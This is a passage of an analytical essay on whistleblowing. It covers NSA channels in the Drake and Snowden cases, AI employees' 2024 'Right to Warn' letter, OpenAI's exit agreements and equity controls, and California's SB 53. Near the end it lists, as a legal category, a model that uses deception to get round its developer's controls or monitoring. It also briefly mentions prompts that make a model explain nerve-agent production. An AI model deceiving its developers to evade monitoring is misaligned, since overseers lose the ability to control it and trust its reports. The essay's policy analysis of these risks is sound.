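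The outcome weakens Crane's account of the documents, but Government Executive reports no finding on whether anyone passed on Drake's name. Investigators could have identified Drake in other ways, since he had worked with the four people who signed the complaint and had spoken to officials in the NSA and Congress.

In International Business Times' *Edward Snowden demands 'iron-clad' whistleblower protections*, Crane warned that investigating people because they had gone to an inspector general would "shut down the whole whistleblower system". That could happen even if Crane's specific allegation was wrong. An NSA employee who followed the news in 2010 knew that Drake had helped an inspector general and was facing prison, but could not find out how investigators had identified him.

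### Snowden and the dispute over channels

Snowden began copying large numbers of classified documents in the summer of 2012, while he was a contract systems administrator at the NSA in Hawaii. He tried to reach the journalist Glenn Greenwald that December and contacted the film-maker Laura Poitras in January 2013. In May he flew to Hong Kong. On 5 June *The Guardian* published a secret court order requiring Verizon to give the NSA records of its customers' calls, including calls within the United States. Snowden left for Russia later that month.

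Snowden has said that he reported his concerns to more than ten officials. The House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016) found no evidence of this in the NSA's records or the recollections of his supervisors and co-workers. The committee said he could have gone to the inspectors general of the NSA, the Defense Department or the intelligence community, or to the House or Senate intelligence committee, which he could have approached anonymously.

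The NSA did find one relevant email. On 5 April 2013 Snowden wrote to its lawyers about a training course on surveillance rules. The course seemed to him to give executive orders the same authority as laws passed by Congress. A lawyer replied three days later that executive orders have the force of law but cannot override a statute. The committee pointed out that Snowden did not answer, and that he had not objected to any programme in his email. He had also visited an NSA compliance office in June 2012, but the training officer there remembered him complaining about a test he had failed.

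The committee's evidence has limits. To avoid interfering with a future trial, it did not interview Snowden or anyone the Justice Department might call as a witness. Its staff also did not speak to his co-workers, only to officials who had read reports of interviews with them. A passing remark to a colleague could easily have gone unrecorded, and a colleague who remembered ignoring one had a reason not to admit it. Still, a formal complaint to any of the listed offices would probably have left a record, and Snowden has not produced one.

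### Was a contractor protected?

Snowden argued that he could not safely complain because the law did not protect contractors. The committee replied that it "routinely" received disclosures from contractors under the 1998 Act, and cited three sources of protection, though none of them was very strong.

The committee conceded that the 1998 Act did not explicitly forbid reprisal. A 1982 Defense Department regulation did forbid reprisal against employees and contractors who reported possible violations of law or policy. This was the committee's best example, but the committee named no court or board where a contractor could have enforced the regulation. The third source was a statute protecting defence contractors' employees who reported violations of law related to a contract. The committee thought this statute "likely" covered Snowden, but observed that he had made no claims about contracts.

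President Obama's 2012 directive did not fill the gap, because it appeared to apply only to employees (Berry, *Intelligence Whistleblower Protections*, 2014).

The gap in protection did not necessarily close the channel. Snowden was prepared to give up his career and risk prison, so the threat of losing a contract can hardly have been decisive for him. Crane told Government Executive that Snowden avoided the inspector general because "he saw what had happened to Thomas Drake". The committee, by contrast, emphasised that the mass downloading began two weeks after managers reprimanded Snowden over an email argument about computer updates. Both explanations could be true, since a resentful employee can also have good reason to distrust an inspector general, but neither shows what a complaint would have achieved.

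### A programme that its overseers had approved

The telephone records programme collected the phone numbers, time and length of each call, but not what people said. The government relied on section 215 of the Patriot Act, which allowed the FBI to obtain business records that were "relevant" to an authorised terrorism investigation. It argued that the records of millions of ordinary people were relevant taken together, because analysts might need to search any of them for a suspect's contacts.

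The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which hears government requests for surveillance in secret, accepted this argument in 2006. More than a dozen of its judges renewed the programme, usually every 90 days. Suppose that in 2012 an NSA contractor had decided that the law did not permit such a collection and had complained through official channels:

| Possible recipient | Its part in the programme | What it could have done |
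|---|---|---|
| NSA inspector general | Checked whether staff followed the court's rules | Reported breaches of the rules, but not overruled the court |
| Justice Department | Applied for the court orders | Changed its own legal opinion |
| Surveillance court | Approved the orders after hearing only the government | Refused the next renewal, but it had no procedure for hearing an employee |
| Intelligence committees | Received briefings on the programme | Proposed a change in the law, without explaining the reason in public |

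The contractor would have been reporting a lawful but contested programme, meaning one that the responsible authorities have approved as lawful but whose legality or wisdom others would dispute if they knew about it. A channel built to detect violations has difficulty with such a programme because its officials begin by asking whether someone broke the rules. Here the rules were in dispute, and the people who would judge the complaint had already accepted the government's reading of them.

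George Ellard, the NSA's inspector general at the time, more or less confirmed this. At a conference in February 2014, he said that a complaint from Snowden would have led to a review of the programme, which would have found that the NSA was acting within the law. He also thought his office could have explained to Snowden what he had misunderstood. So many judges had approved the programme that an inspector general could hardly have said anything else.

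An employee who noticed the NSA breaking the programme's own rules would have had a straightforward violation to report. In 2009, for example, the Justice Department told the surveillance court that the NSA had been checking incoming records against a list of about 17,800 telephone numbers, of which fewer than 2,000 met the required standard of suspicion. The court reacted sharply and for several months required its own approval for most searches, but it treated the problem as a failure to follow instructions and allowed the collection to continue.

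In explaining why the contracting statute fitted Snowden's case badly, the House committee wrote in its report that he disagreed with NSA surveillance "on policy and constitutional grounds". The urgent concern procedure excludes policy disagreements, but that exclusion should not cover a constitutional objection, which is a claim about law. An official who regards the legal question as settled may still treat the objection as a policy disagreement.

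### Senators who knew and could not say

If the contractor had got past the inspector general and reached the Senate intelligence committee, two of its members, the Democrats Ron Wyden and Mark Udall, would already have known about the programme and opposed it. In May 2011, as the Senate prepared to renew section 215, Wyden warned in the chamber that when Americans learned how their government had secretly interpreted the Patriot Act, "they will be stunned and they will be angry". Udall gave a similar warning. The interpretation was classified, so neither could describe it, and Congress extended the section for four years.

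The executive branch had prepared a classified paper about the programme for members of Congress to read before that vote. The Senate committee invited all senators to read it, but the House committee did not offer it to all representatives, so many members may not have known what they were voting to extend. Even the senators who had read the paper could not discuss it with constituents or outside lawyers.

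At a public hearing on 12 March 2013, Wyden asked James Clapper, then the DNI, whether the NSA collected "any type of data at all" on millions of Americans. Clapper answered "No, sir", and then "not wittingly". Wyden had sent him the question the day before, and Wyden's staff asked Clapper's office after the hearing to correct the answer. Clapper did not correct it publicly until the programme had become known. In June he wrote to the Senate committee that his answer had been "clearly erroneous".

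A false statement to Congress about an intelligence activity is an urgent concern, so an NSA employee who watched the hearing could have reported Clapper's answer without having to argue about section 215. But the committee would have learned nothing new from the complaint, because its members had already received briefings on the programme. The answer misled the public and the members of Congress who had not been briefed.

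Either Wyden or Udall could have described the programme on the Senate floor, because the Constitution protects members of Congress from prosecution for what they say in debate. The Senate could still have punished him, and he would probably have lost his seat on the committee and his access to further secrets. The two senators could also have asked the committee to begin the formal procedure for releasing classified information, but most of its members supported the programme.

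A whistleblower can use a channel to reach someone who agrees with them and still change nothing. Wyden and Udall had the information and the right to vote on the programme, but they could not persuade enough colleagues without being able to argue in public. Secrecy also kept voters from pressing those colleagues.

Snowden called Clapper's testimony a "breaking point". The House Intelligence Committee replied that the mass downloading had begun eight months before the testimony. This is a strong objection to the claim that the testimony prompted the copying, but a weaker one to Snowden's broader complaint that official oversight had failed to inform the public.

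### What changed after the disclosures

Before 2013, people who wanted to challenge secret surveillance in court could rarely prove that it affected them. The published order gave Verizon's customers that proof. The American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights group and Verizon customer, sued within a week.

The first judges to rule on the programme disagreed about whether it was legal. In December 2013 a judge in Washington found that it probably violated the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches. Less than two weeks later, a judge in New York ruled it lawful. In May 2015, in *ACLU v. Clapper*, a federal appeals court in New York held that section 215 had never authorised the programme, because the government's interpretation of relevance had no real limit. The court did not decide whether the programme was constitutional. In September 2020 another appeals court, in *United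 States v. Moalin*, also held that the collection had broken the law and added that it might have been unconstitutional. The court still upheld the defendants' convictions, finding that the records had not tainted the evidence at trial.

Congress ended the NSA's bulk collection of phone records in June 2015 with the USA FREEDOM Act. Phone companies then kept the records, and the government needed a court order based on a specific search term to obtain them. The Act also allowed the surveillance court to appoint outside lawyers to argue against the government in important cases. The judges had previously heard only the government's side, which was one reason a mistaken legal interpretation had survived for so long.

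These results support the view that public disclosure corrected something official channels had not. But they apply only to the telephone records programme. Snowden also revealed PRISM, through which the NSA obtains foreigners' communications from American internet companies, and Congress has repeatedly renewed the law behind it.

### The harm attributed to Snowden

According to the House committee, Snowden removed about 1.5 million documents. The committee said most of them concerned military, defence and intelligence activities of interest to America's adversaries, and had nothing to do with programmes affecting individual privacy. It also wrote that his disclosures had deprived the agencies of sources of intelligence that had saved American lives, and that the government had spent hundreds of millions of dollars limiting the damage.

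The House Intelligence Committee's leaders from both parties endorsed these conclusions. In its *Intelligence Committee Approves Snowden Report* (2016), the Republican chairman, Devin Nunes, called Snowden a traitor, and the senior Democrat, Adam Schiff, described the damage as "profound". International Business Times' *Congressional report finds Edward Snowden did 'tremendous damage' to US* reports that Snowden's lawyer, Ben Wizner, called the committee's report dishonest and said that the committee had found no credible evidence of harm and that the disclosures had led to historic reforms.

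Outsiders cannot settle this disagreement because the committee's examples remain classified. Some of the harm also depends on whether foreign governments obtained the documents. The Defense Department did not know which ones they had, so it reviewed all 1.5 million. Eight of the 13 issues it listed in 2016 concerned military capabilities, and the committee wrote that American troops would be at greater risk in a future conflict if Russia or China had the information. Snowden has denied sharing the full collection with anyone. The committee cited a Russian parliamentarian's remark that Snowden had shared intelligence with Russia, but this is weak evidence because the parliamentarian may not have known or may have wanted to embarrass the United States.

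The Verizon order was a single document, but with the government's later admission that the telephone records programme existed, it was enough for the lawsuit and for most of the debate about section 215. By August 2016 the press had published or referred to less than a tenth of one per cent of the documents Snowden took. Someone can think he was right to reveal the programme but wrong to remove more than a million files on other subjects.

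An inspector general or committee could have received the Verizon order without exposing any of those files, which is the main advantage of disclosing to people with security clearance. But an official recipient in 2013 would very probably have left the programme in place. Both of Snowden's options therefore had drawbacks. A channel that could have put the legal question before an independent judge, with someone arguing against the government, might have reduced them.

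### The cases that nobody hears about

The Drake and Snowden cases are famous because they ended in a prosecution and a flight abroad, so they are a poor guide to how often official channels fail. Suppose a contractor tells the House committee that an agency keeps intercepted calls longer than its rules allow. Committee staff question the agency, which deletes the calls and changes its software. The contractor keeps their job, and the episode stays classified. A channel could succeed this way every month without the public learning of it.

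The House committee's remark that contractors routinely use the channel is a reminder of such cases, but the committee did not say how many contractors had come forward, whether their complaints led to changes, or what happened to their careers afterwards. Some failures also stay out of public view. If the agency had convinced the committee that the calls were harmless and quietly declined to renew the contract, the public would not have heard about it.

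Even the Trailblazer audit might have remained unknown if Drake's prosecution had not drawn attention to it. The intelligence committees could give a better picture by publishing how many complaints they receive each year, how many come from contractors and how many lead an agency to change what it does. They would not need to name any programme, and could combine several years if a single year's numbers were small enough to identify someone.

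## The right to warn: what AI employees asked for and what keeps them silent

Snowden could either make an official complaint that would probably have changed nothing or break the law. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked AI companies for rules that would spare them a similar choice. They accepted that employees should first report dangers confidentially if their company had an adequate channel, but wanted to be free to go public if it did not. Until shortly before then, OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares that could be worth millions of dollars.

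### Who signed the letter, and why

*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) is an open letter to the companies that build the most advanced AI systems. Eleven of the 13 signatories worked or had worked at OpenAI, and the other two came from Google DeepMind. Six withheld their names, including all four who were still at OpenAI. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of either company who signed openly. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

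The signatories argued that AI companies know a lot about what their systems can do and where their safeguards fall short, but have only weak duties to tell governments and none to tell the public. Employees could disclose this information, but their confidentiality agreements let them raise concerns only with the companies themselves. Whistleblower law offered little help because it mostly protects reports of illegal activity, and "many of the risks we are concerned about are not yet regulated".

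Suppose an engineer finds that a new model gives unusually good advice on growing a dangerous virus, and the company decides to release it anyway. The engineer can report possible fraud if the company has told investors that the model cannot do this, but if it has said nothing, there may be no violation to report. An intelligence employee in a similar position has stronger formal protection, because the rules against reprisal cover reports of a substantial and specific danger even when nobody has broken a law.

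Some readers found the letter's supporting evidence thin. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* observed that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the organisers, made only one specific complaint in the accompanying press coverage. He said some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 without proper testing. Microsoft denied this at the time. Platformer added that the signatories' agreements might explain why they said so little. Outsiders could not tell whether the signatories were holding back serious evidence or had none.

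### The four principles

One signatory, William Saunders, had spent three years at OpenAI. Saunders, in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, distinguished trade secrets, which another organisation could use to copy a system, from the much larger body of information that a company simply keeps to itself. The letter asked companies to commit to four principles, which treat these kinds of information differently:

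1. Companies should not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with benefits an employee has already earned. Saunders applied this to opinions and public facts, so a company that complies gives up no secrets.
2. Companies should set up a verifiably anonymous process for reporting risks to the board, to regulators and to an independent organisation with relevant expertise. Saunders wanted outsiders to receive each report at the same time as the company. His example of a bad channel is a telephone line to a single board member who can tell who is calling and may prefer to keep the matter quiet.
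3. Companies should support open criticism and let employees raise concerns about risks in public too, as long as trade secrets stay protected. An employee could reveal that managers had said they did not care whether a system made fair decisions, because a competitor could not copy anything from that.
4. Companies should not retaliate against employees who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed. Once an adequate anonymous process exists, employees should try it first. Until then, they should remain free to report their concerns to the public.

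The second principle resembles the intelligence channels in that employees disclose secrets only to a short list of trusted recipients. But in those channels, an urgent concern complaint passes from one official to the next, and each can delay it. If the board, a regulator and an independent organisation all receive a report at once, no single recipient can stop it.

### When the channel fails

The fourth principle has no counterpart in the intelligence system, where employees may not publish classified information no matter how badly the official channel works. Under the principle, a company with a poor channel can no longer require its employees to stay silent, which gives it a strong reason to build a good one.

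Saunders gives an example in which company policy allows 30 days to answer a concern, and an employee who hears nothing by then talks to a reporter, revealing as little confidential information as possible. The complainant in the 2025 case about Tulsi Gabbard finished submitting the complaint on 21 May. Under a similar rule, the 30 days would have ended on 20 June, more than seven months before the first members of Congress saw the complaint.

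That complaint also shows the risk of such a rule. It concerned extremely sensitive intelligence, and neither inspector general who examined it found its main allegation credible. Publishing it could have exposed the intelligence over a claim that may have been wrong.

The letter does not define an "adequate" process or explain how to tell when one has failed. In Saunders's example, the company never replies. The case is harder if the company investigates, answers on the 29th day and says it has decided to accept the risk. The employee may then think the process has failed even though the company thinks it worked. Saunders acknowledged that the principles were not laws and would need more detail.

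An independent organisation could help settle such disagreements. Saunders suggested that it might announce, without giving details, that it had received several confidential concerns and considered the company's behaviour irresponsible. Senators Wyden and Udall issued a similar warning about the Patriot Act in 2011, but Congress still renewed the relevant section. Such a warning would probably achieve more if a regulator could see the evidence and had the power to act on it.

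### What OpenAI asked departing staff to sign

Kokotajlo worked on governance and safety at OpenAI for two years and resigned in 2024. According to AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case history from a group that supports AI whistleblowers, he refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement because he wanted to remain free to criticise the company. In May he wrote online that the equity he had given up by refusing was about 85 per cent of his family's net worth. The equity had vested, meaning he had already earned it, and news organisations estimated its value at $1.7 million to $2 million.

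The news site Vox obtained the agreement. Its reporter Kelsey Piper wrote, in a passage quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, that it banned former employees from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives. Even admitting that the agreement existed would break it, so people who signed could not warn colleagues about what awaited them when they left. AIWI cites an estimate that more than 500 people may have signed.

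Although Kokotajlo refused to sign, he was still bound by the confidentiality agreement from when he joined OpenAI. He could say that he had lost confidence in the company, but he could not publish the internal information that might have persuaded others.

Vox published its story on 17 May 2024. According to AIWI, OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours. The next day its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so. He apologised for the provision and said he had not known about it. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* reports that documents later leaked to Vox showed Altman and other senior executives had signed papers containing such terms. The signatures made his explanation less convincing, though executives may sign papers without reading every clause.

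On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that the company also released them from the ban on criticism, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", meaning that the company had also promised not to criticise the employee. This exception may have mattered most for people who left after a dispute, since they had the most reason to negotiate such a promise.

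Lawmakers continued to press OpenAI, and Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan wrote to Altman that employees who criticised the company "would lose all vested equity". Their letter made the penalty sound automatic, whereas Bloomberg described a risk that depended on whether OpenAI enforced the agreement. OpenAI says it never did. But a threat can keep people quiet even if it is never carried out, and nobody can count how many criticisms former employees withheld.

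### Control over share sales

Former OpenAI employees who kept their equity could still have trouble selling it. The company's shares did not trade on a stock exchange, so employees relied on tender offers, in which the company arranges for investors to buy shares from staff. OpenAI's exit documents stated that people who did not sign would be ineligible for future tender offers, according to CNBC's *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company's control over their millions of dollars* (2024). OpenAI replied that in practice it had offered all eligible former employees a chance to sell at the same price, regardless of what they had signed.

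Another document let OpenAI buy back a former employee's stake at any time for its "fair market value". Former employees had reported to the tax authorities that their units were worth $0 when they received them, and some feared that the company could use the same figure to take their equity for nothing. OpenAI said it had never required a repurchase at that price.

In June 2024 the company changed many of these rules, as CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024) reports:

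| | Earlier rules | Rules announced in June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Sales limit | In at least two tender offers, $2 million for former employees and $10 million for current ones | The same for both |
| Order of sales | Former employees typically sold months later | Both take part in the same offers, but current employees have priority if too many people want to sell |
| People who had joined a competitor | Separate sales outside the official tender offer | The same treatment as other former employees |
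| Forced sale at fair market value | At OpenAI's sole discretion | OpenAI promises not to enforce it |

Under the earlier limits, an employee with $10 million in equity could have sold it all in one tender offer before resigning. A former employee with the same amount would have needed five offers, or about five years at OpenAI's planned rate of one a year, if the value stayed the same. Anyone who expected to criticise the company after leaving would have had to worry throughout that period about being excluded from the next sale.

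This power resembles an intelligence agency's power to suspend a security clearance. In both cases the employer can seriously harm the employee without accusing them of anything, and can give a plausible administrative reason. Doug Brayley, a lawyer, told CNBC that private companies generally give themselves wide discretion over buying back equity.

Company-run share sales remain important. Canadian HR Reporter's *AI liquidity* cites a June 2026 estimate that early employees and investors at OpenAI and Anthropic had sold about $14 billion in shares privately over five years. Listing on a stock exchange would take away much of a company's control over when former employees could sell, but their shares would still lose value if people believed their warnings.

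Markov, a former OpenAI employee, described that conflict to Fortune (2025) when he and 11 others supported Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company in a court filing. He said that a large fraction of his life's savings was in OpenAI equity and that he stood to lose a lot of money if Musk won. He took part anyway, but others in his position may not. Even a perfect ban on silencing agreements would not remove this financial incentive to stay silent.

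### The complaint to the securities regulator

In July 2024 news organisations reported that OpenAI whistleblowers had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which forbids companies from obstructing reports to it about securities violations. According to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*, the whistleblowers asked the SEC to find out whether the company had illegally restricted workers from speaking about the risks of its technology.

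Senator Chuck Grassley followed up with a letter asking Altman how many employees had requested to disclose information to federal authorities since 2023, and whether OpenAI had permitted each disclosure (Grassley, 2024). A channel to a regulator is of little use if employees have to ask the company before using it.

The SEC has not announced any action on the complaint, according to AIWI. Even a successful complaint would have had a limited effect on the problem described in the open letter. The SEC can protect someone who reports that a company misled its investors, but it has no general responsibility for dangerous AI models.

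### What trade secret law allows

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 already gives employees immunity from criminal and civil liability under federal and state trade secret law if they disclose a secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer. Their sole purpose must be to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Employees may also include a trade secret in a court filing if the document is sealed.

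Imagine that an employee has a company's secret test results, which show that its model can plan a serious cyberattack:

| What the employee does | Does the immunity apply? |
|---|---|
| Gives the results confidentially to a state official because the company appears to have lied to customers about them | Yes |
| Shows them to a lawyer to find out whether the company has broken the law | Yes |
| Gives them to the same official because the model is dangerous, without suspecting any violation | No |
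| Sends them to a British regulator | No, because the immunity covers only American officials |
| Gives them to a journalist | No |

The immunity depends on a suspected violation, so it has the same gap that the open letter criticized. An employee who merely thinks a lawful decision is reckless is not guaranteed immunity. The employee could look for a possible violation to attach to the warning, but the official might then investigate the company's advertising and overlook the danger of its model.

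The Act also does not forbid a company from firing someone for a disclosure that the immunity covers. It requires employers to mention the immunity in confidentiality agreements with employees and contractors, but the penalty for leaving it out is mild. An employer that omits it can still sue an employee for taking trade secrets, but cannot collect extra damages or lawyers' fees under the Act.

Much of what an employee might want to report is not a trade secret. An email in which an executive orders staff to skip a safety test might embarrass the company but have no value to a competitor. The company would have to rely on its confidentiality agreement to keep the email secret, and the statutory immunity covers only liability under trade secret law.

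The Senate's intelligence bill for fiscal 2027 would make some disclosures riskier. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee, section 811 would make it a crime to send trade secrets outside the United States without authorisation or to incite someone to steal them, and would extend the reach of the existing offences. The section's other changes concern companies based in Russia, China, Iran and North Korea, which suggests that its main target is foreign espionage.

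Still, AI companies have offices and safety partners in several countries. An employee in California who sent secret test results to a government institute in London might risk prosecution under the new offence, and the 2016 immunity would not help because it does not cover disclosures to British officials. Someone who encouraged an employee to copy the results might risk prosecution for incitement. Either person's risk would depend on what intent prosecutors had to prove. An explicit exception for good-faith safety reports to allied governments would remove much of the uncertainty.

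### Agreements that deter people even when they are unenforceable

A confidentiality agreement can keep people quiet even if no court would enforce it. GAO's *Protections for Whistleblowers and Others* (2026) examined how private employers encourage or discourage reports to the government. GAO interviewed officials from four federal agencies and specialists from six organisations that work with whistleblowers or advise employers. Most of the specialists said that overly restrictive or unclear agreements deter employees, who may not realise that a broad clause is invalid. Some said that employees may give up because they cannot afford a lawyer to explain the clause.

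Officials at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which investigates unfair business practices, gave more direct evidence. Some agreements require signers to tell their employer about any contact with law enforcement. The officials said that some potential witnesses had refused to cooperate or limited what they said because of an agreement, while others had spoken only after alerting the company, which gave it time to prepare its answers.

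GAO did not focus on AI companies, and it chose the organisations for their experience, so its findings cannot show how many AI employees stay silent. The FTC's experience is still relevant because the commission cannot protect people from reprisal for reporting to it. An employee may have a legal right to speak to an agency that cannot help if the employer finds out.

The specialists also described problems that a better contract would not solve. Many employers can monitor their staff's communications and may find evidence of a report. Some employees fear that other companies in the field will refuse to hire them, a fear that may be especially strong in frontier AI, where only a few companies offer similar work.

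An unenforced clause can still cause trouble, as a dispute at Google DeepMind showed in November 2026. Employees in London protested against contracts that banned them for life from criticising the company. 24 Канал's *Працівники Google кажуть, що їм заборонили розповідати правду про ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a *Washington Post* story, reports that many had signed the ban to get the job. OpenAI, by contrast, had presented its agreement to employees when they left.

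Google replied that it did not apply the restriction to former employees and had already changed the contracts of new employees, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026). The protesters wanted it to change the old contracts too. If Google does not intend to enforce the restriction, it would lose little by deleting it. Employees, though, have to decide whether to rely on a statement that later management could withdraw.

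### What the companies' policies promise

OpenAI has had an anonymous hotline since about April 2024, and a spokesperson pointed to it when the open letter appeared. In October 2024 the company published its Raising Concerns Policy, which it updated in January 2026. According to AIWI, the policy forbids retaliation and recognises employees' right to report to government agencies. But AIWI warns that the promise against retaliation may not be legally binding, and that the policy does not clearly separate the people who handle reports from the company's lawyers, human resources staff and executives. An employee who reports a concern about an executive's decision needs to know whether that executive can influence the investigation.

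The January 2026 edition of the AI Safety Index, published by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, scored AI companies on whether their secrecy and non-disparagement agreements allow whistleblowing about safety. Anthropic received 10 out of 10 for stating explicitly that such agreements cannot prevent such whistleblowing. OpenAI and Google received 7. Meta, xAI and the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba received 0 because they had disclosed no such protection.

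The scores measure what companies disclose, so a company could score 0 despite having a good private policy, or score well for a public policy it ignores. When the index appeared, OpenAI was still the only major AI company that had published its full whistleblowing policy. Anthropic had shared details of its policy and promised to publish it. Anthropic had used non-disparagement terms in its standard severance agreements, but a co-founder said in July 2024 that the company had begun removing them the previous month and would not enforce the old ones.

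These policies meet part of the open letter's request by offering some protection from retaliation and a place to report concerns, but an internal hotline does not send a concern to the board, a regulator and an independent organisation at once. California's SB 53 now requires large frontier developers to have an anonymous internal channel, so its existence no longer depends entirely on each company's goodwill.

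### A disputed dismissal

In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, its vice president of product policy. Beiermeister had opposed a planned "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT produce erotic text. TechSpot, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reports that the dismissal came after a male colleague accused Beiermeister of sex discrimination. Beiermeister called the accusation "absolutely false". OpenAI said the dismissal had nothing to do with any concern Beiermeister had raised.

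Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, emphasize the timing more. They write that OpenAI dismissed Beiermeister within weeks of the objections, which included concerns about child safety, and that almost nobody could prove retaliation in such a case. They see that uncertainty as a warning to remaining employees.

The timing justifies questions but cannot settle them. An investigator would want to know when the colleague first complained, who made the decision, and how OpenAI had treated other executives facing similar accusations. OpenAI holds nearly all of that evidence. It may also have had a genuine disciplinary case that some managers were glad to have.

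Before the question of motive arose, Beiermeister might have had to show that the objections were of a kind that whistleblower rules protect. An adult mode can be lawful, and executives often disagree about whether to launch a lawful product. Objections only to the company's strategy would resemble the policy disputes that intelligence whistleblower rules exclude, but a warning that the product would expose children to sexual material would be much closer to a report of danger. The public accounts are not detailed enough to show how specific the concerns were.

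### The case for confidentiality

AI companies have good reasons to keep some information secret. A competitor that learned how a company had trained a model could save years of expensive research. Saunders accepts this, and gives the example of an employee who misuses a whistleblower form to leak intellectual property unrelated to any concern.

Companies also worry about staff who move to a rival. Elon Musk's company xAI sued OpenAI, accusing it of hiring several xAI employees and encouraging them to steal confidential information. In February 2026 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case but allowed xAI to amend its complaint. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026) reports that Lin wrote that xAI had pointed to eight employees who left at around the same time but not to any misconduct by OpenAI. The fear of theft is reasonable, but companies can also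 suspect it when employees have merely changed jobs.

OpenAI had a partial justification even for its unpopular rules on share sales. It told employees that the law required it to share certain information with everyone in the same tender offer, and that past offers had revealed unpublished details of its dealings with Microsoft. It had a reason to keep those details from people working for competitors. That does not explain why people had to sign an exit agreement to take part, a requirement that had much less to do with protecting financial information.

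Secrecy can also make a company safer. Engineers may write more frankly about a model's failures if they do not expect their words to be made public. And some information is dangerous to publish. An employee who discovers prompts that get a model to explain how to make a nerve agent should not post them online.

These arguments justify keeping trade secrets from competitors and dangerous instructions from the public. They are much weaker grounds for banning criticism that reveals nothing confidential, or for an agreement that keeps evidence from a regulator. The employee with the nerve agent prompts could tell the public that the model has a serious flaw without explaining how to exploit it, but someone with the authority to make the company fix it would need to see the prompts.

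## California's SB 53: who is protected, for reporting what, and to whom

California's SB 53 gives some AI company employees a legal right to give a public official evidence of a danger, even if the company has broken no law. Governor Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Most of it consists of transparency rules, which require frontier developers to publish safety information and report serious incidents to the state. Its whistleblower rules protect employees who work on the most serious risks when they report either a catastrophic danger or a breach of the transparency rules. An older California law protects other employees, but only when they report legal violations. Outside contractors have no clear protection under either law.

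### What California law already protected

Section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code forbids employers in every industry to punish employees for reporting something they have reasonable cause to believe is a violation of law. It protects reports made to a government or law enforcement agency, to someone with authority over the employee at work, or to a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the violation. In *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, the legal research group LawAI calls this the most important existing whistleblower law for frontier AI employees, but points out that it does not cover serious dangers that break no law.

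Before SB 53 there were few AI safety rules to violate, so section 1102.5 was of little use to someone worried about a dangerous model. SB 53 created several such rules:

- A frontier developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. The rule exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.
- A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.
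- A large frontier developer, meaning one with annual revenue above $500 million, must publish a safety framework and follow it.

Breaking any of these rules violates state law, so every employee can now report it under section 1102.5. Suppose a large developer's framework promises that outside experts will test each new model for help with biological weapons, and the company skips the test. An accountant who notices that nobody paid the testers can report this to the state with legal protection, even though an accountant's job doesn't involve safety. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* describes as the law's major success this increase in what employees can report.

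### Who counts as a covered employee

The right to report a lawful danger belongs only to a "covered employee". In the enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), this means "an employee responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". There are four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), changes them or steals them, and this results in death, injury or property damage.
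- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model uses deception to get round its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

Three of the four involve actual harm, but the list determines who is a covered employee, not what that employee may report. A security engineer whose job is to prevent the theft of model weights is responsible for the risk of an incident whether or not a theft has ever happened. The references to harm have caused confusion, and San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* concluded that employees generally have no protection until somebody has been hurt.

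The scope of the definition is less clear. LawAI notes that a broad reading could include anyone with some responsibility for information security, while a narrow one could include only the part of the safety team that handles catastrophic risks. It expects most employees whose work relates to AI safety to be covered, but thinks a court may have to decide. Employees therefore have to guess whether they are covered before making a report. The definition also does not mention former employees, so someone who resigns over a danger, as Daniel Kokotajlo did at OpenAI, cannot be sure of protection for a warning made afterwards.

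The employer must also be a frontier developer, which means it has trained or begun training a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. In January 2026, LawAI counted only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known to have passed that threshold, and only OpenAI as a large frontier developer. Newer models have probably made that count out of date. Once a company qualifies, its employees may also report dangers from its smaller general-purpose models, because the whistleblower rules do not require the reported model to meet the computing threshold.

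### What a covered employee may report

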